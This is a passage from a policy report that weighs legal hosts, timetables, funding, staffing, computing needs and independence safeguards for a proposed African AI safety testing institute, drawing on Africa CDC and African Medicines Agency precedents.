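Other provisions also saved time. The Commission's chairperson could appoint interim staff immediately. The headquarters went to the AU's existing seat in Addis Ababa, which avoided a contest between would-be hosts, and the AU's own budget bore the cost. Ebola had also given governments a reason to hurry. An AI institute would have the same legal advantages if its statute copied these articles, but governments might not feel the same urgency.

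The drawback was that Africa CDC depended on the Commission. It had legal personality only "from and through" the AU, and could sign agreements only within the AU's rules. Its director reported to the Commission through the social affairs department. The New Times reported that this made it hard to take decisions when an outbreak needed an urgent response.

In February 2022 the African Union's Assembly decided to make Africa CDC an autonomous body. Its *Decision on the Operationalization of Africa CDC* delegated the changes to the Executive Council, which approved a revised statute that July. The first director-general took office in 2023 and can summon heads of state to discuss a health crisis, which the previous director could not. Later that year the Executive Council allowed the staff to grow from 300 to about 970, according to Devex's *Africa CDC takes another step toward greater autonomy*.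 An AI institute could also start under the Commission's control and become autonomous later, but it would most need a reputation for independence in its first years.

Confidentiality would need particular care. The 2016 statute has the same wording on open exchange with member states as the draft medicines treaty, but lacks the treaty's principle of confidentiality. It also gives Africa CDC and its staff diplomatic privileges and immunities. For an AI institute, such privileges and immunities might protect a developer's files from the host government, but they could also make it harder for the developer to sue over a leak. A contract could deal with this by sending disputes to arbitration.

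### A unit inside an existing AU body

The simplest option within the AU is a new team in its Commission or its development agency, AUDA-NEPAD. The team would not need a statute or treaty, because its host already has the legal capacity to sign agreements.

The AMA began this way. In 2009 AUDA-NEPAD took on a programme to bring national medicines rules closer together, and ran it until the agency was ready. AUDA-NEPAD also has some experience of AI. Yilma and Wodajo note that it was involved in drafting an AI strategy by 2022 and published a continental AI roadmap in February 2025.

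If the institute is a unit inside a host organization, whoever runs the host can reassign the unit's staff or hold back a report. A development agency that promotes AI, for example, might not welcome bad test results for a project it supports. A unit would still suit the first year or two of work on public models, when it would hold few secrets and have little to negotiate with developers.

### Hosts outside the AU

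Smart Africa could act as quickly as its board allowed. Wiaterek and colleagues thought the working group they proposed for its Africa AI Council could start immediately. Partners including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, have helped provide the Council's secretariat, so the alliance would not have to supply all the staff itself.

Their brief does not discuss whether Smart Africa could sign a testing agreement or protect a developer's secrets. Both questions would have to be settled before it hosted a laboratory. The Council has members from Google and Microsoft, so a rival developer would probably insist that they not see its material. Smart Africa is also not an AU organ, so its decisions would not bind the AU's members.

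A university can usually sign contracts, hire staff and accept grants without asking any government. It can also sign confidentiality agreements that a developer's lawyers recognise and a national court can enforce. Universities exist to publish, however, so the contract would need to specify what researchers may disclose and when. Students and visiting academics would have to work on separate systems. The university would answer to its own governing council and funders. A consortium is harder to contract with, because either one member signs for all or the developer negotiates with each.

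Africa CDC's regional collaborating centres are a precedent for a national institute that serves its neighbours. They are existing institutions, one for each of the AU's five regions, that support countries beyond their own borders. Each region chooses its centre, and Africa CDC's board approves the choice. The board must review the centres at least every five years and can replace one that performs poorly.

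If Kenya's AI safety institute took on this role for East Africa, it could start with the staff and legal powers it already has. Neighbours could accept its results through memoranda between regulators, without a treaty. Medicines regulators have done this in at least three of Africa's regional economic communities, according to Ismail and colleagues. But the institute would still answer to the Kenyan government, so Uganda or Tanzania might doubt its results on a system made by a Kenyan company. A developer might also worry about which Kenyan agencies could see its files.

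### Advice, shared certification or binding decisions

The institute's powers affect which hosts are realistic. The Hausa health-advice model for Nigeria and Niger shows the difference.

**An institute that only gives advice** would send both health ministries the model's error rates, and each would decide what to do. Governments would give up little beyond their contributions and the ability to block an awkward report. Any of the six hosts could do this work. The risk is that nobody acts on the findings. Africa CDC's statute makes health ministries and disease control agencies its national contact points, and an AI institute could likewise name one office in each country to pass reports to the right regulator. Governments could also promise to reply within, for example, 60 days and give reasons if they reject a finding.

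Under shared certification, the institute would list a model as having passed a common test, and regulators in Nigeria and Niger could rely on the listing instead of repeating the test. The regulators would keep the final decision, but they would have to agree on the pass mark, lend assessors and share incident reports.

The medicines programme tried this in a pilot that ended in October 2025. In the pilot, 78 assessors and 72 inspectors appointed by AU member states reviewed 21 priority drugs by a common procedure. Twelve joined a continental list and two failed. The other seven were deferred to a later round according to Ismail and colleagues, but withdrawn according to the European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. The successful drugs took between 194 and 208 days to reach the list. These figures cover only the shared opinions and do not show how quickly national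 regulators then approved the drugs.

East African regulators have used a simpler method for more than a decade. One country assesses a medicine in full and shares its findings, and the others decide whether they agree. For the Hausa model, Nigeria's regulator could do the main assessment and Niger's could check the findings against its own treatment guidelines.

A medicine's formula stays the same, but the developer of a hosted AI model may change it every few weeks, so a certificate that took 200 days to issue could describe a version no longer in use. The institute could start with models that run offline, since their weights change only when someone installs a new version. Each certificate should name the version, language and use that the testers examined, and carry an expiry date.

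If the institute's decisions were binding, Nigeria and Niger would have to keep a model that failed its assessment out of their clinics, even if their own ministries disagreed. They would give up the final decision on a product in their own market, and would have to agree on where a company could appeal. An Assembly decision alone could hardly make the institute's decisions binding. It would take a treaty, and new laws in every participating country so that the decisions had force in national courts.

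The African Medicines Agency's history suggests that governments would refuse to give a continental institute the final say. Under the 2017 draft treaty, the agency would have been responsible for "evaluation and decision-making" on selected medicines for priority diseases. The agency that opened in 2025 instead gives scientific opinions and leaves decisions to national regulators. Ismail and colleagues consider this respect for sovereignty critical to persuading countries to ratify the treaty. One of them runs the agency and has reason to present the compromise favourably, but the change from the draft supports their account. Governments that kept the final say over medicines are unlikely to give it up over AI, which most of them have barely begun to regulate.

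Shared certification works better when national laws match. In January 2016 the African Union's Assembly adopted a model law on medicines, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It adopted Africa CDC's statute in the same decision, the *Decision on the Specialised Technical Committees*. A similar model law for AI could let national regulators rely on the institute's tests and require companies to cooperate with testers. Until countries passed it, the institute would need regulators that already have powers, such as data protection authorities and central banks, to act on its findings.

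Emergencies may justify a limited exception. Africa CDC's statute lets it send responders to a cross-border health emergency in consultation with the affected countries and notify the Commission afterwards. TechTrendsKE describes a similar, hypothetical service that governments could call on when someone uses AI to disrupt an election. The institute could then send specialists quickly without gaining the power to shut down an AI system.

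### Two timetables

Suppose the Assembly endorses an AI safety institute in February 2027. The table applies the intervals from Africa CDC to the decision route and those from the medicines agency to the treaty route.

| Step | Assembly decision | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly endorses the idea | February 2027 | February 2027 |
| Assembly adopts the founding text | February 2029, after 2 years | February 2031, after about 4 years |
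| Text takes effect | February 2029, at once | November 2033, after 33 months |
| Institute opens | February 2030, after 12 months | October 2037, after 47 months |

The treaty institute would open more than seven and a half years later. If ratification took as long as it did for the Malabo Convention, the treaty would not take effect until about 2040.

These dates are illustrations, because each column is based on only one precedent. The AU could shorten the treaty route considerably by choosing a headquarters and recruiting staff while countries were ratifying, and the institute might then open soon after November 2033. Having a text ready at the start would shorten both routes. If the Assembly adopted a finished statute in February 2027, the institute could open in February 2028. If it adopted a treaty the same day, the institute would open in October 2033.

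The statute could also take longer to draft than Africa CDC's did. Yilma and Wodajo trace the AU's AI strategy to a request from ministers in 2019, about five years before the AU adopted it. If the statute took as long, the institute would not open until about 2033. That is still earlier than it would open under a treaty that moved at the pace of the medicines agency's, but too late to help with any system African governments are buying now.

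### Speed, legitimacy and a later move into the AU

An Assembly decision is quicker than a treaty and covers all 55 members from the first day. But a government can vote for a new body at a summit without discussing it at home, and may then ignore its reports. Ratification makes a government examine the commitment under its own procedures, and makes it harder for the country to stop paying or cooperating later. A treaty therefore gives an institute firmer support, but from fewer countries. A treaty would be worth the long wait if members wanted to give the institute binding powers, but an Assembly decision should be enough for advice or voluntary certification.

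A university or Smart Africa could begin sooner than either, with less authority. The medicines programme shows that work can start in one organisation and move to another once governments are ready. The Executive Council named the programme as the foundation for the AMA years before the treaty existed. In January 2026 AUDA-NEPAD formally handed over the programme, including its finances, legal affairs, technical work and digital systems. This was a transfer between two AU bodies, though, and bringing in an outside project would be harder. It would probably depend on four conditions:

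- The AU would have to recognise the project early as a possible foundation for its own institute. Otherwise it might set up a competitor.
- Contracts with developers and funders would have to allow a transfer to a successor. Without such a clause, the AU could inherit the staff but lose the model access, confidential files and grants.
- The project would need to own its tests, software and data, or hold licences that it could pass on.
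- Governments from all five regions would need a role in overseeing the project from the start, so that it did not arrive at the AU as one country's or one donor's creation.

The AU could also leave the laboratory in place and designate it as an official centre, as its AI strategy already envisages for safety. Africa CDC's statute is a poor template for this because one article requires regional centres to be government-owned, while the next also allows institutions that give government bodies substantial support. A university might meet only the second rule, so an AI statute should specify whether universities are eligible.

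## Money, staff, computing power and independence

Heads of state can vote to create an institute, but it also needs money for staff. In November 2026, 63% of the AU's more than 3,000 approved posts were vacant, according to Biddah's *Ablakwa calls for African Union financial independence, urges urgent institutional reforms*. At that vacancy rate, an AI team with 15 approved posts would have five or six people. The institute could seek money elsewhere, but every funder has its own interests.

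### What African governments pay for

Member states expect to finance almost 99% of the AU's operating budget in 2027, but only about 4% of its programmes and 12% of its peace and security work. In 2015 their leaders promised to cover 100%, 75% and 25% of these respectively. Ghana's foreign minister, Samuel Okudzeto Ablakwa, told ministers in Accra, "We pay for the lights, but we ask others to pay for the work." Amani Africa's *The funding of the AU from member states is a ‘farce’* puts the members' share of the whole 2025 budget at 32.9% and outside partners' share at 58.1%, which leaves 9% unexplained.

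If an AI institute inside the AU funded its salaries from the operating budget and its tests from the programme budget, African governments would pay the staff while donors decided which tests went ahead. The founders could avoid this by funding a minimum number of tests from the operating budget.

In 2016 the AU agreed that members would raise their contributions through a 0.2% levy on eligible imports from outside the continent. Sixteen states were applying it in 2018 and 17 in 2025, according to Amani Africa's *African Union’s financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty* (2026). By November 2026, 18 of the 55 members were applying it. The African Union's undated page *Sustainable Financing* states that more than 40% of members do not pay their yearly contributions. This figure is probably old, because the page seems to describe the problems that the levy was meant to solve.

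Governments do sometimes pay. By August 2026 they had put $350.2 million into the AU's Peace Fund, 87.5% of the original target (Olugbode, 2026, *Nigeria Tasks AU on Innovative Financing to Strengthen Peace, Security*). But the fund had paid out only about $39 million. In November the chair of the AU Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, complained that administrative obstacles kept the money from being used in crises (ABC Color, 2026, *La UA pide un mayor esfuerzo financiero a los Estados miembros*). An institute would need its own authority to spend, or it could wait months to buy a server even when it had the money.

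This is also a bad time to ask the AU for a new institute. The AU has planned an austerity budget for 2027, according to Channel Africa's *AU operating with only 30% of its required staffing levels*. Youssouf wants governments to raise the $200 million ceiling on their yearly statutory contributions, but he has also proposed a group of ten ministers to recommend how to streamline the AU's structures. Supporters of an AI institute would be making their request while that group considered which AU bodies to merge.

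### Who else could pay

The table compares five sources. Its entries on speed and influence are judgements.

| Source | What it offers | Speed | How it could bend the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU member states | Legitimacy and a claim to permanent funding | Slow | Members may keep testers away from police systems and propaganda |
| African development banks | Large sums raised in Africa | Moderate | A bank may want good results for projects it has financed |
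| Foreign governments | Existing programmes and technical contacts | Fairly quick until the programme ends | Their own security worries may come first |
| Foundations | Flexible grants | Quick, but grants are often short | Staff may choose topics that produce results before the next application |
| AI developers | Money, free use of models, engineers | Probably quickest | Staff may avoid results that embarrass the company |

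African development banks have shown they will pay for continental work. In 2024 the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) pledged $210 million to the Peace Fund over three years. One-twentieth of that would pay for a small AI laboratory for the same period. However, the AU has already asked such banks to support its main development programmes, so an AI institute would have to compete for their money. A bank that lends money for data centres or digital identity systems would also have a financial interest in the results of some of the institute's tests.

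The Cape Town hub depends on foreign government money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO). FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), a review of their joint programme (AI4D), values the programme at £63.6 million, of which Britain provides £53 million, or 83%. The programme also pays for much else, and the funders' launch announcements give no separate figure for the hub.

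These funders probably have the most influence when they approve a plan. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* describes the hub as the first laboratory in its network devoted to policy and governance. The UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* lists technical tools, governance frameworks, community engagement and a role in global rule-making among the hub's tasks. Nothing suggests that either funder has interfered with the hub's findings, but a laboratory that followed these priorities would probably hire more policy researchers than test engineers.

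British funding is also shrinking. *UK aid spending set to fall by around 42%*, from the aid watchdog ICAI, compares spending in 2023 with plans for 2027–28. Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda and Malawi are among the countries facing sharp cuts, in some cases of 80–90% over three years. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculates that British bilateral support for Africa is falling by more than half, to its lowest level in 25 years. AI4D may escape these cuts, but the current programme ends in March 2029, so an institute that opened in February 2028 would have little more than a year of it left.

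African ministers worry about the conditions attached to foreign money as well as about losing it. The Citizen's *SA Pushes for AU financial independence* (2026) reports that AU members are concerned about prescriptive funding terms and external influence.

Some of the money for AI evaluation in Africa already comes from developers. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, helps to fund the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which will pay for experiments to find out which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. The other funders are IDRC, the FCDO and Community Jameel, a philanthropic organisation. Google sells AI models, so it has an interest in the results. The alliance has given the work to two specialist evaluation organisations, the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab and IDinsight, which partly separates the funders from the findings. This is much safer than a company paying an institute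 to test the company's own model, though the evaluators may still want further grants from the same funders.

Free use of a model can create the same dependence as funding. If a developer gives an institute credits worth $50,000, staff may plan a year of tests around them and find it hard to publish findings that would end the arrangement. For models already on sale, the institute could buy access through an ordinary account. This would also make it harder for the developer to recognise the testers and treat their questions differently.

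### A first team of 15

A team that tests deployed and open-weight systems in three languages might consist of:

- a director
- four engineers to run models, build tests and check the scoring
- a security specialist and a statistician
- three language leads, for example for Hausa, Swahili and Amharic
- a health specialist and a finance specialist
- a lawyer, a person to brief governments and publish results, and an operations manager.

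The language leads would share the scoring with clinicians, loan officers and other native speakers. They would recruit these scorers by the hour, train them and compare their marks. A small institute might be most tempted to leave out the statistician, but without one it could easily report a difference of two or three answers as a real gap between models.

Most of the people who could fill these posts work outside government. Segun and colleagues write that people in the diaspora, universities and civil society do much of the research and policy work on African AI safety. Of their paper's own 25 authors, four listed a European university as their affiliation and none listed an African ministry or regulator. Many of the others work at research organisations in Africa, including the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council.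 These affiliations cover only one group of authors and provide little information about engineers at companies.

An institute could let some of these people keep their university jobs part-time, or let a specialist in Europe work remotely for part of the year. It would have less control over their time, and they could not work with confidential models from home. But it could start sooner and take fewer people away from the teams that already test AI models in African languages.

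Pay is hard to estimate because there is no reliable published scale for AI evaluators in Africa. The budget below assumes $120,000 a year for the director and each technical specialist, including taxes and benefits, and $60,000 for everyone else. These amounts may be too high for some cities and too low for an engineer who can work remotely for an American company. The institute could partly make up for lower pay by offering interesting work, the right to publish and contracts of at least three years.

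Long contracts require predictable money. *Financing the African Union on mindsets and money*, an older study, found that unreliable payments from members and donors had led to management and staffing problems across the AU. Annual grants would probably cause the same problems, since the best people will start looking for other jobs about three months before each grant ends.

The right training would widen the pool of testers. Segun and colleagues recommend online courses, school lessons and public campaigns, which may help people to question a chatbot's answers but won't produce many testers. To train testers, the institute could take six paid fellows a year from regulators, universities and health ministries, and have each of them work on a complete test, from writing the questions to answering the developer's objections. The home employer would keep the fellow's job open, and the institute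 could make a final payment once the fellow had been back in that job for a year.

Such a programme would slow the laboratory at first. If each fellow needed a tenth of a specialist's time, six fellows would take up 60% of one full-time post.

### How much computing power the work needs

Published figures for Africa's share of the world's data centres range from 0.6% to 2%, mainly because they measure different things. Capital FM cites an estimate of 0.6% of global capacity, which normally means the electrical power available to the computers. Segun and colleagues cite 2% of the world's data centres, which appears to be a count of buildings. If both are right and refer to the same period, the average African data centre has about 30% of the capacity of the average data centre worldwide. Neither figure measures the number of AI chips, and both include data centres that can't run a large model,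 such as those that only store bank records.

Whichever figure is more accurate, Africa has far too little computing capacity for its 18% of the world's population. But this shortage matters much less for a safety institute than for a company that wants to train models.

**Testing through a developer's interface** needs little more than laptops, a reliable connection and money for fees, because the model runs on the developer's servers. A test the size of AfriGuard, with about 2,000 requests in each of ten languages, would use 20 million tokens if each request and its answer used 1,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it would cost $200 per model. Agents use far more tokens, but even GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost only $168.

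Running an open-weight model requires enough memory to hold it, plus some spare memory to work in. The memory needed to hold it, in gigabytes, is roughly the number of parameters in billions multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 31 billion parameters, such as Gemma 4 31B, takes up 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on one AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes at half a byte each and can run on a good laptop. But a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each, which is more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold.

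**Training a large model** is a different kind of project. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations for training at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Running the finished model takes about 2 × N × T, where T is the number of tokens it reads and writes. The ratio between them is therefore

6ND ÷ 2NT = 3D ÷ T

and the size of the model cancels out. If developers trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible figure, training would take 1.5 million times as many calculations as the 20-million-token test. A single chip that sustained 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 52 minutes to run the test on the 31-billion-parameter model, and 147 years to train it. Real tests use chips less efficiently than this, but a test that took ten times as long would still finish within a working day.

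Adapting an existing model takes a moderate amount of computing power. The AfriGuard team trained its own small filter, and an institute with one good server could do similar work.

Segun and colleagues argue that a shortage of computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated evaluations of frontier models. This is true of the largest open-weight models and of research on the inner workings of models, but for closed models the main obstacles are fees and permission.

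An institute could rent servers abroad within days, but it would then depend on a foreign company and that company's government, much as it does for closed models. It would also lose control of any confidential material it sent to those servers, such as questions drawn from patients' consultations. Buying a server avoids these problems, but delivery may take months and the machine needs cooling and backup power. A small institute could rent servers for tests that use only public material and buy one server for the rest.

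### When governments and developers have something to lose

Some of the governments that would fund a continental institute use AI to watch their citizens. Activists in Uganda object to the police's facial recognition cameras, and activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will misuse similar cameras in Bulawayo.

The institute could learn something about such systems without police permission by testing the commercial product. Segun and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. It misclassified 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. Those rates do not apply to police cameras, which match faces to a list of suspects. An African institute could run a matching test with photographs of volunteers and publish the share of people the product mistakes for someone else.

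A more accurate facial recognition system is also more useful to a government that wants to identify protesters, and a good test score could help that government defend the purchase. A report on facial recognition should therefore also cover who may search the system, whether a court has to approve the search and how a wrongly identified person can appeal. If the police refuse to answer, the institute can publish the refusal and should not certify the system.

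A developer that pays for a test wants a good result, or at least a delay before a bad one becomes public. It may also offer jobs to the people who test its models. The Samawati Collective's new council has tried to deal with some of these pressures by letting its members decide their positions without funders or governments. The council's initial term is two years, which may be long enough for a body that only gives opinions, but a director who had to seek reappointment that often could hardly risk angering a large member state.

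A continental institute could write stronger protections into its founding text and its grant agreements:

- **Choice of tests.** Staff choose by published criteria, such as how many people use a system and how badly it could hurt them. Anyone can nominate a system, and the board cannot remove one from the list.
- **Publication.** The institute announces each test when it starts and publishes the result within 60 days of finishing. Developers and governments see a draft for 20 of those days. They can correct facts and ask staff to withhold details that would help an attacker, but cannot stop the report.
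- **Fixed terms.** The director serves once, for five years, and the board can dismiss the director only for listed reasons such as fraud or incapacity. Board members' terms end in different years, so no single summit can replace them all.
- **Limits on money.** No funder provides more than 30% of the budget. Developers can pay only into a common fund, and staff who have worked for a company or own its shares do not test its products.
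- **Outside review.** Each year a panel from universities and other institutes repeats a sample of tests from the original records and publishes what it finds.

Following these rules would take time. A 60-day deadline is slow for a hosted model that changes every few weeks, so staff would need a faster procedure for dangerous faults, perhaps with 48 hours' notice to the developer. The 30% limit means finding at least four funders and writing separate reports for each. Some governments might refuse to join an institute whose tests they couldn't veto. Starting with fewer members would be better than giving every member a veto, because even one suppressed report would make people doubt the others.

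Written rules can't fully protect an institute from its host country, which can delay visas or cut off the institute's electricity. The institute should keep copies of its results and test records with partners in at least two other countries.

### A staged plan

The plan below starts with the team of 15 at an existing university or research centre and runs for two years. If the work goes well, the team grows to 45 people, tests systems in eight languages and has an isolated laboratory for cyber agents. All the amounts are illustrative assumptions except the $168 price of an agent run, which comes from Zero Energy and is probably too high for simpler tasks.

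| Yearly cost in thousands of US dollars | Assumption | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director and technical staff | 7, then 25 people at $120,000 | 840 | 3,000 |
| Other staff | 8, then 20 people at $60,000 | 480 | 1,200 |
| Hourly scorers, writers and translators | 3,600, then 24,000 hours at $40 | 144 | 960 |
| Fees for model interfaces | 300, then 1,500 agent runs at $168; 48, then 240 question-set tests at $200 | 60 | 300 |
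| Computers and power | 1, then 4 servers at $150,000 a year each; $400,000 for an isolated laboratory in the second stage | 150 | 1,000 |
| Fellows | 6, then 20 people at $30,000 | 180 | 600 |
| Office, travel, insurance and legal costs | Lump sum | 250 | 750 |
| Outside review | Lump sum | 80 | 200 |
| Contingency | 15% of the items above | 328 | 1,202 |
| Total | | 2,512 | 9,212 |

The hours for scorers are based on people marking 12 of the question-set tests in full each year in the first stage. Each of these tests has 300 answers in each of three languages, and two people each spend five minutes on every answer. That makes 1,800 hours, and the budget allows another 1,800 for writing, translation and disputed answers. In the second stage, people mark 30 tests in eight languages. Software marks the remaining tests, and staff check a sample. The yearly cost of a server is based on an assumed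 price of $300,000 spread over three years, plus $50,000 a year for power and upkeep.

Permanent staff account for 53% of the first-stage budget, while computers and interface fees together make up about 8%, so the pay assumption is the first one to check. Doubling technical salaries would raise the yearly total by $966,000, to about $3.5 million, while doubling the server price would add only $115,000.

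The first stage would cost about 1.3% of the $200 million ceiling on AU members' yearly contributions, and the second about 4.6%. The second stage's cost is also close to what Congress gives the American centre, but the same amount would pay for more staff in most African cities than in Washington.

The first stage should begin only when:

- at least four funders have signed agreements for two years of costs and a six-month reserve, or about $6.3 million in all
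- the host has accepted the rules on publication and choice of tests in writing
- two ministries or regulators have each named a system they want tested and promised to reply to the findings.

Under the 30% limit, the institute would lose at most $754,000 a year if its largest funder left, and the reserve could cover that loss for about 20 months.

Before the second stage, the institute should have met five further conditions. The thresholds are judgements, and the funders should agree on them at the start so that nobody can lower them later:

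- The outside panel has confirmed the main finding in at least nine of ten tests it repeated.
- Scorers' agreement on which answers are harmful has reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.6, compared with 0.22 in the Hausa health study.
- Three governments have used a result in a decision about a real system and published their reasons.
- No more than two of the seven senior and technical staff have left.
- Funders have committed three years of money for the larger laboratory, and none exceeds the 30% limit.

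A team that started in April 2027 would reach this decision in April 2029. AI4D's current funding ends a month earlier, so the team should not count on that programme for the second stage. If the team had produced sound tests that no government used, hiring 30 more people would not help. It could stay at 15 people and work with the few regulators that wanted its results, or give its question sets to universities and close.
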